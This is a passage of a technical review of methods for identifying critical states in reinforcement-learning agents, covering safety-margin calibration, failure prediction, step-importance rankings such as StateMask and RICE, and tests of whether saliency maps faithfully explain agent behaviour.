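The experiments used two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider, with two agents each. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, winning by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. The Beamrider agents scored around 7,000 points, which Grushin and colleagues call an intermediate level. Collecting the data for all four agents took roughly a week on one desktop computer with a graphics card.

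The team tested the percentile curves by fitting them to 800 tuples, minus the 5% with the highest proxy values, and checking them against the other 200. The percentile error is 0.95 minus the share of test cases that stayed under the curve. It ranged from −0.05 to 0.02 across all agents and values of n, so 93% to 100% of test cases stayed under the curve. That is a good result, but it pools all proxy values. The team roughly calculates that the estimate at any single proxy value rests on the equivalent of 35 to 51 tuples, and that its error could reach 0.08 to 0.10.

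Two results in Pong were unexpected. The A3C agent almost never lost a point, yet its proxy appeared to underestimate the importance of situations with proxy values between 4 and 8. An agent can evidently play well without accurately judging how much is at stake. For the APE-X agent, 16 random actions sometimes did more damage than 32. The agent could fail to recover after the random actions ended and lose a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 actions than after 32.

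Pong agents lose too rarely to show whether margins shrink before a failure, so that test used 100 episodes of Beamrider. The average margins, in random actions, were:

| Agent | Tolerance | 4 steps before death | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |
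| APE-X | 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

The A3C agent's margin was well below average four steps before it died. The APE-X agent's margin provided essentially no warning at four steps, when it was slightly above average at a tolerance of 0.5. It fell to 0 one step before every death, but its average was only 0.97, so a margin of 0 may also have been common at other times.

### Would watching 5% of decisions prevent half the losses?

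Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising just 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider. They base this on the proxy, whose value was in its top 5% just before 47% of that agent's deaths (22% for APE-X). Inferring that supervision would prevent those losses takes several more steps.

The first is time. Atari agents commonly act on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 60 frames per second. If these agents did too, one step lasts about a fifteenth of a second, which is too short for a human supervisor to react. The 47% figure doesn't apply to earlier steps. The A3C margins suggest that a warning four steps ahead might be possible, but Grushin and colleagues don't report how often equally low margins occurred when nothing was about to go wrong.

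The warning may also come too late for anyone to prevent the death. One step before it, the ship may be in a state where every action fails, like the car in state C. Nobody replayed the final steps with better actions to see how many deaths were still avoidable. The calibration data also leave out the last 32 steps of each episode and the 5% of tuples with the highest proxy values, so the lookup table has no data from some of the most urgent moments.

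Supervision takes more effort than one would expect from the 5% figure. If one person supervises 20 trucks, and each is in a flagged state 5% of the time, independently of the others, then on average one truck needs attention at any moment, but two or more need it about 26% of the time. Grushin and colleagues did not test human supervisors. Woods and colleagues, who repeat the 47% figure, also leave human trials to future work.

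*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a more recent experiment on simulated robot-arm tasks, does act on its warnings, but it hands control to a second policy instead of a supervisor. A small network reads the internal activations of the robot's policy and predicts whether the attempt will fail. When the prediction crosses a threshold, a policy about nine times larger takes over for at least 30 steps. The smaller policy alone failed in 646 of 700 attempts, and AEGIS rescued 10.1% of those. Takeovers at random moments rescued 5.1%. Another control, which gave the larger policy the same amount of time at moments chosen without the signal, rescued 4.6%.

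Good timing therefore roughly doubled the benefit, which is the best evidence so far that flagging moments can prevent failures. But the larger policy was in control for 38% of all steps, and about 90% of the failures still happened. The larger policy's lack of skill doesn't explain this, because it succeeded about 95% of the time on its own in a pilot. The predictor was decent, ranking failing attempts above successful ones about 76% of the time. Chen warns that even accurate prediction may not prevent failures, citing a language-model experiment in which interventions triggered by a very good predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. AEGIS predicts failure, not criticality, so it doesn't test safety margins directly, but its results make "almost half" look optimistic.

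### When the agent's own choice is the mistake

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent is already doing the wrong thing. In state B, behind the braking vehicle, the actions are worth 10, −90 and −90, so a random one is worth −56.7 on average. If the agent brakes, replacing its choice with a random action lowers the expected value by 66.7 points, so the state is highly critical. If the agent wrongly holds its speed, the same replacement raises the expected value by 33.3 points. True criticality is then −33.3, which makes the state look safer than the open road.

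They argue that the proxy usually stays high anyway because it reflects what the agent learned in similar situations. The agent chose the fatal action because it had worked in those situations, and in most of them the choice mattered and the agent got it right. The Beamrider deaths give this argument some support, more for A3C than for APE-X.

This is strange support, though, because the proxy is useful just before a death due to its disagreement with true criticality. Grushin and colleagues expect more accurate proxies to bring further improvements, but a proxy that matched true criticality would give no warning in these cases. They list a better definition of criticality as future work. Comparing the agent with the best available action would fix the problem, but it would require finding that action, which they wanted to avoid.

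The defence also fails for an agent that wrongly rates the actions in state B at 10, 9 and 9, because its proxy value there is low. If the agent happens to brake, the simulation shows a large loss and the calibration records a false negative. If it holds its speed, both measures are low and the problem goes undetected until the crash.

### Agents that lose their sense of criticality

An agent can also learn which states are critical and later lose that knowledge. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) saved copies of their agents throughout training and calculated the variance of the Q-values in each copy. Their first environment was a maze with two cliffs separated by a narrow gap. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling off a cliff.

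They compared two schedules for exploration, the random actions that an agent takes in order to learn. One reduced exploration at a fixed rate, and the other, an adaptive schedule, reduced it only when the average reward reached a new best. They trained five agents on each schedule, and both groups performed about equally well and passed through the gap about 6,000 times. In the heat maps for the fixed schedule, the gap stood out as critical early in training and then faded, while in those for the adaptive schedule it remained visible.

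The fading has to be an error in the agent's estimates. However skilled the agent becomes, moving up or down in the gap still ends on a cliff, so the real Q-values stay far apart. The agent no longer needs accurate estimates for those moves because it has stopped making them.

The second environment was a simulated motorway with four hand-built situations in which the car had little room to manoeuvre. With the fixed schedule, measured criticality rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four, even as the reward kept improving. The adaptive schedule preserved measured criticality in three situations, though agents differed widely in one of them. In the remaining situation, criticality fell after episode 1,500.

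Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied experience in critical states. Their maze data fit this only loosely. The agents that forgot had tried the fatal moves *more* often, while those that remembered mostly moved left and right inside the gap. Another possible explanation is that the fatal moves dropped out of the agent's memory, which held 50,000 past steps, once it stopped making them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also cautions that a high variance in Q-values may reflect the network's uncertainty instead of criticality, so some of the decline on the motorway could be noise disappearing.

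More training can improve an agent's score but ruin its proxy as a warning signal. Calibration by simulation offers some protection. If the agent still plays well but the proxy no longer identifies critical states, simulated random actions will lead to large losses even at low proxy values, and the margins at those values will shrink. The margins will then be too cautious nearly everywhere, which is inconvenient but noticeable. This protection works only if developers recalibrate after every round of training, because the old table was measured on an earlier version of the agent.

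### Small errors instead of random actions

Uniformly random actions suit a game with a handful of buttons. For a robot arm, most of them would be wild swings that no working controller would produce, much like wrenching the wheel on an empty road. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore measure what the worst *small* error would do. Their method, SCRIM, is for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. The criticality of a state is

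C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a), over all errors δ within a set limit,

where a is the demonstrated action and F is a learned estimate of how badly the attempt will turn out.

To find the worst error, a second network, called an adversary, learns to add small disturbances to the robot's actions and receives a reward when the robot fails. This largely resolves the 2023 objection to worst-case actions, because the adversary learns by trial which disturbances do harm and doesn't rely on the robot's own estimates of how good its actions are.

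The results show how much the choice of mistake matters. In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, SCRIM's score peaked just before the grasp, when the gripper was lining up with the handle. Two older measures, the value gap and the variance of Q-values, missed this phase and peaked later, during contact. Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the robots with extra weight on the states each measure scored highly. Average success across four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5% with SCRIM, compared with 46.0% for the value gap and 49.2% for variance. One task, inserting a peg, didn't improve even with SCRIM.

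SCRIM also ran on a real robot arm, without a resettable simulator. The adversary needed 50 practice attempts for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. After retraining, success rose from 56% to 76% on the first task and from 56% to 88% on the second. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, so the first difference could easily be chance. Dropping a cube 50 times does little damage, but the same procedure on a real car would mean training an adversary to crash it. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using simulation or recorded failures for tasks where failure is damaging.

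### Looking ahead from the current state

SPOT, the lookahead method that Gozlan and Goldman apply to traffic signals, simulates the future from the agent's current state. It draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, simulates the result of each distinct one, and repeats this from every new state to a depth of three decisions. The agent makes a decision every five seconds, so the tree covers 15 seconds. The software compares the most likely path with the main alternative and advises the operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

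In the test case, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane just beyond the range of the junction's sensors, so the agent's input looked normal while a queue built up out of sight. Shortly after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene because another signal phase led to less waiting. However, the simulator that built the tree presumably included the blocked lane. At a real junction, the simulator would also need to include the blockage, and an operator who already knew about it would have little need for the warning.

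Sampling from the agent's own policy can also miss important actions. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. If the agent is confidently wrong, the tree may never include the action that would have saved the situation. Sampling actions uniformly at random avoids this problem, but much of the effort goes to actions nobody would take.

Gozlan and Goldman also propose using the trees to list critical states in advance. They would flag states where different actions lead to very different futures, then select examples from different traffic patterns to avoid repetition. They have not yet implemented this summary and are still planning their user studies.

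## Learning which steps decided the outcome, and retraining from them

Replaying every moment of every episode with random actions takes too long for most tasks. A faster approach is to train a second model that ranks the steps of an episode by how much they contributed to the result. These rankings identify steps that matter, but the usual test provides little information about the steps they miss. When developers resumed training from the flagged steps alone, some agents got worse.

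### Predicting the result from a recording

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. One part of the model summarises each step and relates it to other steps and to similar episodes. The last part is a weighted sum over the steps, so the weights can serve as importance scores. The method needs only recorded episodes, not access to the agent's network. But in its basic form it gives every episode the same weights, so step 40 of a Pong game has the same weight whether the ball is near the paddle or far away. To explain a single episode, *EDGE* adds the steps that correlate strongly with the heavily weighted ones.

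Deep State Identifier, which Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) present in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, doesn't even need a record of the actions. One network predicts the return from video frames, and a detector gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the detector towards three goals:

- The frames it keeps should be enough to predict the return.
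- It should keep as few frames as possible.
- The frames it discards should be useless for predicting the return.

The last goal is meant to reduce false negatives, the critical frames that the detector misses. Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a locked door. They had labelled the critical frames by hand. The detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in one number, was 80%, compared with 69% when they trained it on the first goal alone. If false alarms and misses were equally common, the detector missed one critical frame in five.

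Both methods identify steps that predict the result, which aren't always the steps that decide it. A frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle predicts a lost point perfectly, but no action can save the point by then. In a losing game of Pong, EDGE flagged the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent was caught out of position, which is useful to know, but a developer would have to look earlier in the game to find the mistake.

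### Randomising everything that doesn't matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, interfere with the agent instead of predicting its results. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at each state and either lets the agent act normally or replaces its action with a different, random one. The mask has to randomise as many steps as it can without changing the agent's average return. The steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In symbols, the mask's parameters θ should

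minimise |η(π_θ) − η(π̄)|, subject to E[m] ≥ c.

Here π̄ is the agent's own policy, π_θ is the same policy with the mask's random actions mixed in, and η is the expected total return. The variable m is 1 when the mask randomises a step and 0 when it doesn't, so c is the smallest share of steps it may randomise. Without this condition, the mask could get a perfect score by never randomising a step. A step's importance is the probability that the mask doesn't randomise it.

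The formula uses an absolute value to handle agents that make mistakes. If an agent wrongly holds its speed behind a braking vehicle, a mask that only maximised return would randomise that step and mark it as unimportant. StateMask penalises a rise in return as much as a fall, so it should not randomise the step and should flag it as important. Cheng and colleagues tested the maximising version on four weaker agents, and its rankings were less accurate than StateMask's. In the board game Breakthrough, it changed the agent's return by 29%, compared with 13% for StateMask.

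Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can miss important steps when their effects cancel out. If randomising one step loses 10 points and randomising another gains 10, the mask can randomise both without changing η, and neither appears on the list. Because η is an average over many episodes, the two steps could even come from different drives. The formula can also miss a step when another step could do the same job. If a car can avoid a crash by braking at either of two moments, the mask can randomise one as long as it leaves the other alone, so the randomised one doesn't appear on the list.

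Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on 10 tasks, from the pole-balancing task CartPole to the strategy game StarCraft II. Over 500 episodes per task, the masked agent's return differed from the original by 5.17% on average, ranging from 0.00% in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. This is a partial check for false negatives, since randomising an important step by mistake should change the return. However, a mistake that loses one game in a hundred would barely affect the average.

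The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many steps the mask randomised. In practice, Cheng and colleagues replaced the minimum share c with a bonus for randomising and set that bonus to zero in five of the ten tasks, including CartPole. They plot the share of randomised steps for only two games.

### Testing a ranking by randomising its top steps

Guo and colleagues also introduced the standard test of whether such a ranking has high fidelity, meaning that the top steps really drive the result. It uses the same kind of interference as true criticality, but on one stretch per episode:

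1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode and keep the top share, for example 10%.
2. Find the longest unbroken stretch among them.
3. Replay the episode up to that stretch, take random actions until the stretch ends, and let the agent finish.
4. Compare the final reward with the original one.

In the version that Cheng and colleagues use for StateMask, where higher is better, the score is

log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L),

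where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. Suppose an episode has 200 steps, the stretch has 10, and randomising it changes the reward by half the maximum. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. If the stretch is a false alarm and the reward changes by only 2.5% of the maximum, the score drops to −0.7.

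Suppose the same episode has a second decisive moment at step 150, which the method ranks last. The test doesn't include step 150, so the score is still 2.3. A method could find one decisive moment out of ten and get full marks. The test also uses only the longest stretch, so it misses an isolated step even if the method ranks that step first. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several stretches, which would help with isolated steps. Finding false negatives also requires randomising steps with low scores, as Grushin and colleagues did when they calibrated their safety margins.

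On this test, StateMask beat EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates in all ten tasks. One of the two, LazyMDP, uses the value gap. StateMask's lead over EDGE was especially clear in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. They add that neighbouring states tend to have similar value estimates, which makes it hard to tell which states mattered. The same rankings also show where interfering with an agent does the most damage.

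A ranking can be good for one agent and useless for another. Liu and colleagues disturbed a Pong agent's actions in the 30 frames that their detector scored highest. The agent's win rate fell by 78 percentage points, compared with about 55 for 30 frames chosen at random. They then applied the detector to agents whose games it had not been trained on:

| Agents that differ in | Random frames | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
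|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | −63 | −31 | −85 |
| Length of training | −50 | −31 | −84 |
| Network design | −50 | −40 | −77 |

The detector trained on a single agent did worse than chance on all three kinds of new agent. Training on several agents fixed this in Pong. Retraining also produces a new agent, so developers who retrain should at least check that their old ranking still works on it.

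### A later version for groups of agents

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extended StateMask to groups of agents that share which states they have already randomised, to avoid duplicating work. Disturbing the steps it flagged lowered the reward by 15% to 16% in four games, compared with about 12% for StateMask.

These results are weak evidence. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means a better ranking, but then describe their method's drop as the smallest when it is the largest. Their fidelity score measures how similarly the agents behave, so agents that shared the same wrong list could score well. StateMask scores exactly 0.78 on this measure in all four games, which would be a strange coincidence. They also report an average Pong reward of 22.5 for their own method, although a standard game ends at 21 points.

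In Maliha and Hougen's table, the steps EDGE flagged caused a larger drop than StateMask's in all four games, including Pong, Connect 4 and DouDizhu, where StateMask had beaten EDGE in the original 2023 tests. This doesn't clearly show that the 2023 results fail to replicate, because Maliha and Hougen trained separate agents for each method and didn't adjust the drop for the length of the stretch. But the evidence that StateMask outperforms EDGE comes mainly from tests by the team that built StateMask.

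### What retraining achieved

Guo and colleagues repaired agents with a look-up table. They replayed lost games up to the critical steps, tried random actions there, and stored the ones that led to a win. This raised win rates by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points in three games. When Cheng and colleagues reran the procedure on two of those games with EDGE's ranking, the gain was zero in both.

A different repair by Guo and colleagues worked much better. In a game where a simulated runner has to get past a blocker, the blocker had learned to make the runner fall by throwing itself on the ground. EDGE ranked the steps with this behaviour highly when it was applied to the lost games. Hiding the blocker from the runner during those steps raised the win rate by 35 percentage points, while doing the same at steps chosen by other rankings raised it by 9 to 25. Few real systems could use this remedy,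 because hiding hazards such as other vehicles from a car would not make it safer.

For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues returned the simulator to the start of the critical stretch and trained the agent from there to the end of the game. Win rates rose by only 0.47 to 2.42 points in the four games in their main table, where some agents were already close to perfect and had little room to improve. Weaker agents improved more, by 14 points in Pong, 38 in Connect 4 and 69 in Breakthrough.

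It is doubtful that the ranking caused much of this improvement. In Breakthrough, retraining from StateMask's steps gained 69.0 points, no real advantage over the 68.4 from EDGE's steps or the 68.8 from the value gap. Three of the four weaker agents were only halfway through their training, so more training of any kind would probably have helped them, but the comparison doesn't include agents that just trained for longer.

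Controls like this can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues used their detector to decide how many steps ahead an agent should look when learning the game Seaquest, and the average score rose from 1,987 to 4,147. But choosing the number of steps at random gave 3,250, and an ordinary search for the best setting gave 3,937, which is within the margin of error of their result.

### Mixing flagged states with ordinary ones

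*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing controls. It starts some training episodes from the most critical state of a fresh recording and the rest from the task's usual starting point. It also gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Starting a quarter or half of the episodes from critical states worked best, while starting all or none of them that way worked poorly.

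The team tested RICE on eight tasks, and it had the highest average reward in each. Five of them show the range of results:

| Task | Before | More ordinary training | Flagged states only | Random states mixed in | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
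| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |

Retraining only from flagged states made the driving and network-defence agents worse than before, which Cheng and colleagues blame on overfitting. With RICE, flagged states gave a reward of 17.0 in driving, compared with 11.7 for random states, but in Hopper the difference was well within the noise. All of these results measure reward, so they don't show how often the retrained car crashed.

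To compare the measures fairly when retraining their robots, Ciftci and colleagues adjusted the weights so that every measure concentrated the training equally strongly. SCRIM's higher success rate therefore came from which states it emphasised rather than how strongly it emphasised them.

RICE comes with a mathematical argument that rests on three main assumptions:

1. In every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own choice.
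2. The agent already visits all the states that the best possible policy would visit.
3. A policy with a higher return covers those states at least as well as a policy with a lower one.

The bound limits how far the retrained agent can fall short of the best possible return. It grows with the improvement still available from changing single actions, and with the largest mismatch between how often the best policy and the policy that generated the starting states visit any given state. Cheng and colleagues argue that picking flagged states is like sampling from a better policy, which reduces the mismatch and therefore the bound. But reducing the bound doesn't prove that the shortfall itself is smaller. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so the bound may be too loose to be informative.

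The assumptions are most likely to fail where safety matters most. An agent that holds its speed behind the braking vehicle violates the first. RICE relies on this assumption to drop StateMask's absolute value and maximise return plus a bonus for each randomised step. This made the mask about 17% faster to train, with fidelity similar to StateMask's in the team's tests. But essentially the same objective did badly on weaker agents in 2023, and RICE is meant for agents that still make mistakes. If the agent has never met a vehicle that brakes hard, the second assumption fails too, and its recordings contain no such state to flag. Cheng and colleagues say RICE doesn't work well when an agent has seen very few of the states the best policy would visit.

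### Restarting where safety can still improve

An agent may already handle a critical state perfectly, in which case training from that state teaches it nothing. RICE lists this as a limitation, and it may be common if, as Pouget and colleagues suggest, agents learn the most important states first. For language-model agents, *Critical-State RL* narrows the definition to suit training by counting a state as critical only if a label for what happened there is available within a few turns.

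Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) present RARE in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. The method chooses starting states by how much the agent could still improve. Every 10,000 episodes, it pauses training and simulates the agent from a set of saved states. When the goal is safety, it estimates, to within 5 percentage points, the probability that the agent reaches its destination without an accident. The *regret* of a state is the highest probability recorded for similar states minus the state's current probability. If there is no record, RARE assumes the highest is 100%. One version then starts more episodes from states with high regret, and another gives those episodes more weight in learning.

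Choosing training states by regret works better than choosing the least safe ones. Gros and colleagues built a racetrack with narrow passages where even a good driver often crashes, because the car sometimes fails to respond to the controls. When they chose states by low safety alone, the agent spent too much of its training in those passages. When they used regret, training shifted to other parts of the track once the agent could do no better there. The passages resemble state C, where a crash is likely whatever the car does.

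On one racetrack, RARE's car reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, a method that returns to rarely visited states, and 0.5 for standard Q-learning. RARE also did better on the harder maps in the main tests but showed no clear advantage on the easiest. These averages leave out every training run in which the agent never reached the goal, so they may not show how often a method fails completely.

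Unlike true criticality, RARE can detect that the agent's own choice is the mistake, as long as an earlier version of the agent did better in a similar state. If every version has crashed behind the braking vehicle, that state gets extra training at first because RARE assumes that a perfect result is possible. After the next evaluation, the best recorded result is as bad as the current one, so the regret falls to almost zero and training shifts to other states.

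## Tests of whether explanations describe the agent correctly

A reviewer with a list of critical states knows which moments to look at, but still has to judge why the agent acted as it did. If a car braked because of a bridge's shadow and not the tail lights ahead, it may not brake when the shadow is absent. Saliency maps are the usual tool for judging an agent's reasons, but experiments on game-playing agents show that a map can look sensible and still be wrong.

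### What researchers read into heat maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers for claims about agents based on saliency maps and found 46, in 11 of the papers. All 46 equated the highlighted area with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from more runs of the game.

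Some of the claims were untestable. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that an agent "misunderstood" something. Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into three parts: which objects the map highlights, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when someone changes the objects.

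Most saliency methods blur or cover a patch of the picture and measure how much the agent's output changes. The game would never produce the altered picture, so the network may react to it in ways that never occur in play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter move any object and then draws a normal picture.

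### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A famous strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball can reach the top layers. In one frame, the saliency map was brightest on the tunnel, so the agent seemed to have learned to aim at tunnels.

If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall from left to right, and the pattern did not reappear on the new tunnel. The change in the ball and paddle's position relative to the tunnel might have explained this, so they mirrored those too, but the pattern still did not reappear. When they slid the wall sideways instead, the highlighting faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have caused the difference, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left.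 The two sides still differed.

The highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen, or the map may have been misleading from the start. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because, after each change, Atrey and colleagues measured the map but not where the agent sent the ball. Either way, the original map was poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

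### A score and five enemies

The other two case studies used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the agent's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route, which is possible because the game always unfolds in the same way. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000.

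Tampering with the score reduced the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so the map correctly marked the score as important. But the score's brightness on the map followed nearly the same course under every kind of tampering. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27, and only one of the correlations was statistically significant. Nobody could have told from the map which kind of tampering would reduce the reward most.

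In the last case, enemies seemed to light up when they came close, as if the agent were watching for them. Over 1,000 frames, only one of the five enemies was noticeably brighter when closer, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness. When the researchers moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.03, and none of the five correlations exceeded 0.07 in either direction. The pattern the researchers thought they had seen while watching the game was mostly absent.

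The three hypotheses concern agents trained with one algorithm, and the researchers chose them because the maps looked interesting or the behaviour was well known. The tests show that a convincing map can mislead, but not how often it does.

### Scrambling the network

Everything an agent has learned is stored in the weights of its network. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, an explanation of what the agent learned should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers. They randomised the output layer, drew a new map, randomised the next layer down, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a second test, they compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

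Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed when the weights were scrambled. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without training. A map that outlines a pedestrian can therefore look right even if the network has not learned to recognize pedestrians.

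Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight test on agents for Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that cover or blur parts of the picture, using 1,000 states from each game and three measures of similarity between maps:

| Method | Result of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
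| Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, SARFA | Maps changed clearly on all three measures |
| Noise Sensitivity | Maps changed too little when the output layer was scrambled |
| LIME | Maps changed on two measures but stayed very similar on the third, which compares edges |

Noise Sensitivity's failure is more worrying than LIME's, because its inventors designed it for agents like these and the output layer has the greatest effect on which action the agent picks. The method adds up changes in the values of all actions. When Huber and colleagues made it count only the chosen action, its maps depended much more on the trained weights. LIME's result is probably harmless, because LIME divides the picture into the same patches every time, so the borders remain even when the patches' importance changes.

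A method could pass the test by responding to every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong objects. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the pictures contain several objects but only one determines the label. As Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a failure may only mean that the network's structure produces plausible maps for that particular combination of method and task.

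### Scores that depend on the test

Huber and colleagues also measured how well each map identified the pixels that influenced the agent. They hid the whole picture, then uncovered about 1.2% at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest on the map, and recorded how quickly the agent's original output returned. It should return sooner with a good map than with a random one.

The result depended heavily on what replaced the hidden pixels. Occlusion Sensitivity makes its maps by covering patches in black. On Pac-Man, it scored 3.08 when the test also used black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random noise, it scored 0.54, compared with 0.85 for random maps. Switching the method to grey patches raised its score under noise to 2.98 but lowered its score under black to about the level of random maps. A developer who ran only one version of the test could have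 judged the method excellent or useless, depending on the version.

Methods also differed in what they explained. SARFA was best at finding the pixels that made the agent prefer its chosen action over others, and Occlusion Sensitivity was best at finding those that made it rate the situation as good or bad. Every method except SARFA often highlighted the game score in its maps, presumably because a high score means the game is going well but is little help in deciding where to move next. Someone reviewing a critical state needs a map that explains the chosen action, because they want to know why the agent braked, not why it expected the drive to go well.

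Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compared seven methods on four games with numerical inputs, and five of them on two games with pictures. One test hides the inputs that a method ranks as important, which should change the agent's decisions. Another hides the unimportant ones, which should leave the decisions alone. The figures below are the share of decisions that stayed the same, averaged over different numbers of hidden inputs:

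| Method | Lunar Lander: important hidden | Lunar Lander: unimportant hidden | Flappy Bird: important hidden | Flappy Bird: unimportant hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| SARFA | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| TabularLIME | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

In Flappy Bird, hiding the inputs that six of the seven methods ranked as important changed fewer decisions than hiding the ones they ranked as unimportant, so by this test their rankings were backwards. The exception was TabularSHAP, Xiong and colleagues' own method, which trains a set of decision trees to copy the agent and then explains the trees.

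A third test nudges the important inputs slightly and measures how much the agent's output changes. In Lunar Lander, TabularSHAP ranked first of seven methods when the test hid the important inputs but fifth when it nudged them, while TabularLIME went from fifth to first. Overall, Xiong and colleagues found that methods based on gradients did better than those that cover or disturb the input. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had found almost the opposite, with a simple method of covering inputs usually reconstructing agents' actions best. The two studies used different agents and tests, so both could be right.

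Explanation methods also disagree outside reinforcement learning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It also warns against reading too much into this, because many of the methods calculate different quantities and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Two methods that disagree about why a car braked may therefore both be correct, but this doesn't give a reviewer the single explanation they expected.

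XRL-Bench also tests stability, which it measures as the largest ratio of the relative change in an explanation to the relative change in the input. On CartPole, the most stable method scored about 14 and the least stable about 55, so with the least stable method a 1% change in the input could alter an explanation by roughly half. For image classifiers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites work showing that changes too small for a person to see can alter a saliency map. But stability isn't always desirable. If the agent switches from holding its speed to braking at a distance of 20 metres, the explanations at 19 and 21 metres should differ.

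### Which failures carry over to critical moments

The problem with unnatural pictures mostly doesn't affect methods that pick out moments. Tests of those methods replace the agent's actions with random ones that the agent could have taken, and the game's rules determine what happens next. The agent can still end up in unfamiliar situations, but only ones that the game allows.

The weight test does carry over, but in a different form, with the method applied to an untrained agent. Such an agent acts more or less at random, so replacing its actions with random ones barely lowers its reward, and true criticality is near zero everywhere. If a method still marks the ball approaching the paddle in Pong as critical, its output reflects the game rather than the agent. EDGE and Deep State Identifier could fail this test because they learn from recordings without using the agent's network. The test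 would be irrelevant to the risk categories that Rieder and colleagues calculate from a world model, because those are meant to be the same for every agent.

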